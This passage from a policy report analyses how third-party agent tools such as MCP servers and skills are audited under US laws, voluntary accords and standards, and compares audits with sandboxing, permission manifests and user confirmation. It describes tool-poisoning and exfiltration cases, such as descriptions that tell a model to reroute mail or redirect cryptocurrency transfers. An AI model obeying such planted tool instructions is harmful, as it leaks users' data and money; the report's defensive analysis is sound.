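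The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

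These are good rules for independence, but the lab still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The audit provisions also don't require a second auditor to repeat some of the work.

The auditor checks whether the lab has followed the Act's rules on managing and reporting catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The email server in the earlier example would do $2 million of harm if it turned malicious, which is 1/500 of the financial threshold.

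The Act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. `postmark-mcp`, for example, copied its users' mail without any help from a model, so the exclusion would apply however large the loss. Tool poisoning is different because the model carries out the attacker's instructions. If a poisoned tool could lead a model to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, the lab would have to consider that risk, and the auditor could ask how it had done so. That would still be an audit of the lab's risk management, and these provisions don't require the auditor to inspect the tool's code.

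A lab could change this voluntarily. The Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor checks that it has. If a lab promised in its framework to have the 500 most used tools in its directory audited, the Illinois auditor would have good reason to check whether it had done so. But the prospect of that check also gives the lab a reason to leave such promises out.

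### New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as in Illinois law.

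Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law also doesn't apply to companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. That exempts the volunteer, the German firm and nearly everyone else who writes MCP servers.

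California's governor approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the first, which his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* accurately describes as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state to work out by 1 January 2028 how it will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The law expressly doesn't require any company that develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire one.

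SB 813 offers a small incentive to get audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a state register. Registered auditors can't assess systems they materially helped build, and they must tell the client what they couldn't examine, including any gaps in their access. Both rules would suit audits of third-party tools, especially remote servers.

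However, the law covers only audits that assess the controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The volunteer's email server just sends and searches mail when a model calls it, so it probably isn't an AI system under the law's definition, which requires the ability to infer how to generate outputs. A security firm could probably audit the server without registering, but the firm's clients would then get none of the law's protections. An audit of the lab's assistant might cover how the assistant uses such tools, but only if another state law required controls on that use.

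More duties may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The California laws would make it easier to require audits of tools later, because the state would already have a register of auditors and rules to keep them independent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the work.

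According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A model that follows a poisoned tool's instructions might do this, so an auditor could reasonably test how well the model resists tool poisoning. But a company could meet this commitment even if no one had examined the email server.

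The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Three of them run tool directories, so those meetings would be a natural place to agree on how to share the cost of audits, though the accord doesn't commit them to discussing it.

### Technical standards and who tests against them

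The Model Context Protocol specification is the standard that applies most directly to the email server. Its 2025 versions require a server to validate its tools' inputs, control who can use the tools, limit how often they run and clean up their output. A host must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

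Developers can publish a server without anyone testing whether it meets these requirements. Testing could still miss a server like `postmark-mcp`, because the requirements are meant to prevent mistakes by honest developers.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, has drafted a similar list for MCP. The *OWASP MCP Top 10* includes leaked credentials, tool poisoning, tampered dependencies, command injection and weak authentication. Developers can use it as a checklist, and auditors can use it to plan an examination. OWASP doesn't certify servers, so the reliability of a claim that a server "follows the OWASP Top 10" depends on who checked it, which will often be the developer.

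The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls. In August 2025, it proposed selections from the catalogue for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue already has controls for reviewing suppliers and using independent assessors, so an organisation could apply it to third-party tools. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but most private companies don't have to, and NIST doesn't inspect their tools.

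A voluntary standard can become more important when a law refers to it. In Illinois and New York, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. If NIST or the labs agreed on a standard for vetting tools, developers might have to address it in those frameworks, at least for tools that could contribute to a catastrophe, which would still exclude most email servers.

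### The rules compared

| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it cover third-party tools? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Yes, through a written agreement; no audit; open-source tools exempt | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Labs that sign it | Only as something that affects the model's risk | Underlying duties from 2 August 2025 |
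| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial software makers; lighter duties for open-source stewards | Yes, if sold commercially or built into a product; mostly self-assessed | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products | Liability for some tools, but no duty to audit; non-commercial free software exempt | 9 December 2026 |
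| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Company that has others process personal data | Right to audit a remote tool's operator, but no duty to use it | 25 May 2018 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No; yearly independent audit of the lab's own compliance | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No; no audit required | 1 January 2027 |
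| California SB 813 | The state, which designates auditors | No; audits are voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Probably not, if the tool isn't itself an AI system | 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No; external audit of each company's controls on its models | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| MCP specification | Developers of servers and hosts | Yes; no test before publication | No legal date |
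| OWASP MCP Top 10 | Nobody; a voluntary checklist | Yes; OWASP doesn't certify servers | No legal date |
| NIST security controls | US federal agencies; voluntary for most companies | Yes, through supplier reviews; NIST doesn't inspect tools | Selections for AI proposed in August 2025 |

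## Limiting what tools can do as an alternative to auditing

Some dangerous third-party tools will pass whether labs or independent auditors check them. One objection to both kinds of auditing is therefore that we should assume some tools are bad and instead spend the money on limiting the damage any tool can do.

### The case against relying on checks

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* makes most of this argument and backs it with a test. CertiK, a security company, wrote a web search skill that looked ordinary but had a flaw that let whoever controlled its remote service make it load any code. CertiK uploaded the skill to ClawHub, where one check rated it suspicious and another hadn't finished, but the skill still installed without a meaningful warning. CertiK then used it to open the Calculator on the host computer, as harmless proof that it could run a command there.

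CertiK concludes that a platform has to expect misses like this and limit the damage. It points out that Apple reviews apps for the App Store and also isolates them from one another on the iPhone. CertiK sells a skill scanner, so this argument doesn't promote its own product.

Cost makes the objection stronger. An audit covers one version of one tool, so the total cost grows with every new tool and update. A limit built into a host covers every local tool the host starts, including tools nobody has examined, and it still applies after a rug pull. It also works even if nobody detects the attack. If a calculator skill can't open files or use the internet, it can't steal passwords, however well its author has hidden the malicious code.

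### Isolation, permissions and allowlists

The containers that auditors use for testing can also protect users. In isolated execution, the host always runs a tool in a container with only the files and connections the user chooses to share. This stops a local tool from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol doesn't require isolation, so a local server runs without it unless the host adds it. Claude Code offers isolation, but users have to switch it on.

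The main drawback of limiting what tools can do is the setup work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. CertiK warns that people will often turn off a sandbox that keeps breaking their tools.

With declared permissions, the developer lists what a tool needs and the host blocks everything else. The developer has to update the list whenever a new feature needs another permission, or the feature will fail. The list is also useless unless the host enforces it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the optional "allowed-tools" field in skills, despite its name, only pre-approves the tools it lists. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available, so a skill with the field can have fewer safeguards than one without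 it. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a host-enforced permission list for skills.

An allowlist names the tools, actions or internet addresses that people may use. OpenAI lets company administrators choose which apps each group of employees can use, block new actions until an administrator has reviewed them, and restrict some apps to approved domains. Employees have to wait for approvals, and companies that use both ChatGPT and Codex have to maintain separate controls for each. Somebody also still has to check tools to decide which ones to put on the allowlist.

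### How AgentBound confines a server

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built and tested a system of enforced permissions for MCP servers. It works in four steps:

1. The developer supplies a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and picks the capabilities it needs from a fixed list, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
2. The user turns each general capability into a specific permission. "Read files" might become "read this folder", and "use the network" might become one web address.
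3. The system installs the server in a container and then blocks all network traffic except to the approved addresses.
4. If anything later asks for a permission outside the manifest, the system stops the server.

Existing servers need no changes, but they need manifests. Bühler and colleagues had language models write these for 296 popular servers. When two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 of the servers by hand, the models' versions agreed with theirs on 96.4% of the individual capabilities. Most of the errors were omissions, which would break a feature but wouldn't expose the user. The researchers also report an accuracy of 80.9% from asking the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests. That figure, which seems to come from 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, is less certain because about three quarters of the developers never replied.

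The team then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight cases, partly blocked one and failed to stop five. One blocked server was presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps but sent the requests to a stranger's address. The code assembled this address from a series of numbers, so a scanner that searched for suspicious addresses could easily have missed it. AgentBound blocked the requests without having to find the address, because it allowed the server to connect only to Google's.

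The attacks that got through stayed within the permissions. One server told the time, but its description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server. Another let an attacker slip commands into a database that the server was supposed to use. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent attacks of this kind. (Eight out of 14 is also a poor guide to real attacks, since the collections exist to demonstrate different techniques.)

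AgentBound slows servers down very little, adding up to about 0.4 seconds at startup and an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation. Choosing permissions narrow enough to help is harder. According to the generated manifests, 83% of the popular servers need outgoing network access and 74% need to read files. A server with both permissions can steal data unless the user restricts it to the right folders and addresses.

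### Limits on what a model can send

AgentBound restricts the server, while OpenAI's parameter constraints restrict what the model can send to a server. A company administrator sets rules for a tool's inputs, and the model can't make a call that breaks them. OpenAI's main example is a `send_email` tool whose `to:` field accepts only addresses at approved domains. An administrator can also limit email searches to messages from approved senders, which keeps some text written by strangers away from the model. ChatGPT has the rules in advance, so it can explain a refusal and help the user rephrase the request.

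Allowing email only to approved domains is a good defence against the poisoned description that reroutes all mail for "secure routing". Even if the model follows the description, the attacker's address fails the check. But the rule doesn't help if the attacker has an address at an approved domain, which is easy to get if the company has approved Gmail.

How much the constraints get in the way depends on the user's work. An internal payroll team that writes only to colleagues can work almost as before. A recruitment firm has to write to applicants at any address, so it would have to make the rule so loose that it gave little protection. OpenAI offers the constraints to administrators of Enterprise accounts, and its whitepaper doesn't report how many attacks they stop.

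### Whether users read what they approve

The simplest limit is to have the user confirm an action before the model takes it. OpenAI requires this when ChatGPT changes data in an outside system. Confirming takes a few seconds, but it protects the user only if she reads the request.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so their actual behavior may be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so asking only about serious actions might hold their attention better.

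Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants on coding tasks, as reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At one point, each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for an email user. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a command is harder to understand than a recipient's name. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with its automated check. Still, the drop during long sessions is what we'd expect if people approve by habit. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code, which is weak evidence on its own because most of the requests are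 presumably harmless.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40%. This second group had mostly chosen "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

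The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, which many real prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Confirmation boxes are also becoming less common. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

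### An email tool that copies every message

The developer of an email tool has at least three ways to get a copy of everything its users send. If the tool runs as a local server, it can open a second connection and send the copy to the developer's machine, or it can add a hidden recipient to each message before passing it to the mail company. The developer can also run the tool as a remote server and save each message as it arrives.

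A container like AgentBound's stops the second connection, because it lets the server contact only the mail company. It doesn't stop the copy to the hidden recipient, which leaves through the permitted connection. It also can't restrict the remote server, which runs on the developer's machine.

Input limits and confirmation fail in all three cases because they act before the tool receives the message. When the model asks to write to John, the rule allows his address, and the user sees his name and clicks "allow". The tool then copies the message. An automated check of the model's actions should miss the copy for the same reason.

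| Measure | Second connection from a local server | Hidden recipient | Copy kept by a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with approved addresses | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Limits on inputs | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| User confirmation | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Company mail system that refuses unapproved recipients | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
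| Permission to send mail but not read it | Protects old mail | Protects old mail | Protects old mail |
| Allowlist of tools | Only if the tool isn't on it | Only if the tool isn't on it | Only if the tool isn't on it |

The company's own mail system can catch a hidden recipient because the finished message passes through it. A tool with permission to send mail but not read it can still steal new messages, but not the ten years of old mail. No limit in the table prevents an approved remote server from keeping what the user sends it. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't control what developers store, and tells companies to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared with an outsider.

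*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that permission to read data doesn't restrict where a program sends the data next. In one of its tests, an agent could read its conversation history and send Slack messages. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they give an attacker a way to get private text out. This combination is common. Noma Security found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally could also read sensitive data and take in untrusted text, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*.

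### Harms that need limits and harms that need inspection

Limits work best against a tool that does something outside its job, such as a map server that reads passwords. They also reduce the harm from some honest mistakes. For example, when the `fetch_url` tool tried to open an internal cloud address for an outsider, a network rule blocking that address would have stopped it.

Inspection is necessary when the harm looks like the tool's normal work. A mail tool has to send mail and a payment tool has to move money, so a host can't easily distinguish a theft from a legitimate request. Someone who reads a local server's code can find the line that adds a hidden recipient to each email. A skill that tells the model to recommend a certain product needs no permissions, so restricting permissions won't stop it and somebody has to read the skill.

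Remote servers are the hardest tools to limit or audit, because the user's host can't confine them and their developers can keep auditors out. If a developer refuses access, the safest option is not to give the server anything sensitive.

No published study seems to compare limits with audits on cost or on the harm they prevent. The closest figures come from Bühler and colleagues, who spent $99.25 on language models to write two sets of manifests for 296 servers, or about 17 cents per manifest. Writing one by hand took about 20 minutes. Either method is far cheaper than any plausible audit, but a manifest only lists what a server needs. The figures exclude the work of configuring each server and the features that users lose. A fair comparison would give two teams, one using limits and the other using audits, the same budget and the same mixture of harmless, flawed and malicious servers, then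 measure how much harm each team failed to prevent.

### Limits for every tool and audits for some

Most people who argue for limits also want some checking. CertiK would keep scans to sort skills and catch obvious abuse. Bühler and colleagues expect AgentBound to complement scanners, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* combines analysis before a skill runs with enforced limits while it runs. Noma, which sells protection for AI agents, argues that nobody can vet every skill, so companies should limit what agents can do, how much they decide alone and whose credentials they use. It still recommends that companies pin server versions and audit the text of skills before using them.

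The obvious way to combine limits and audits is to limit every tool and audit only those with the widest access or the most users. None of these sources recommends exactly this. Noma comes closest, because it recommends more human approval for agents that can do more.

Limits would also make the audits easier. Auditors can use manifests to decide which tools to examine first. For example, they should examine a tool that reads whole mailboxes before one that reads a single folder and never uses the network. If a container lets the email server contact only the mail company, the auditor can concentrate on what the server puts in each message. Auditors can also judge whether a manifest requests more access than the tool needs, which most users can't do.

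Limits still depend partly on the labs, which control hosts such as Claude and ChatGPT. But a lab can build a limit once and apply it to thousands of tools, so it has less reason to outsource the work than it does with audits. Companies can also set some limits themselves already, by running local servers in containers.
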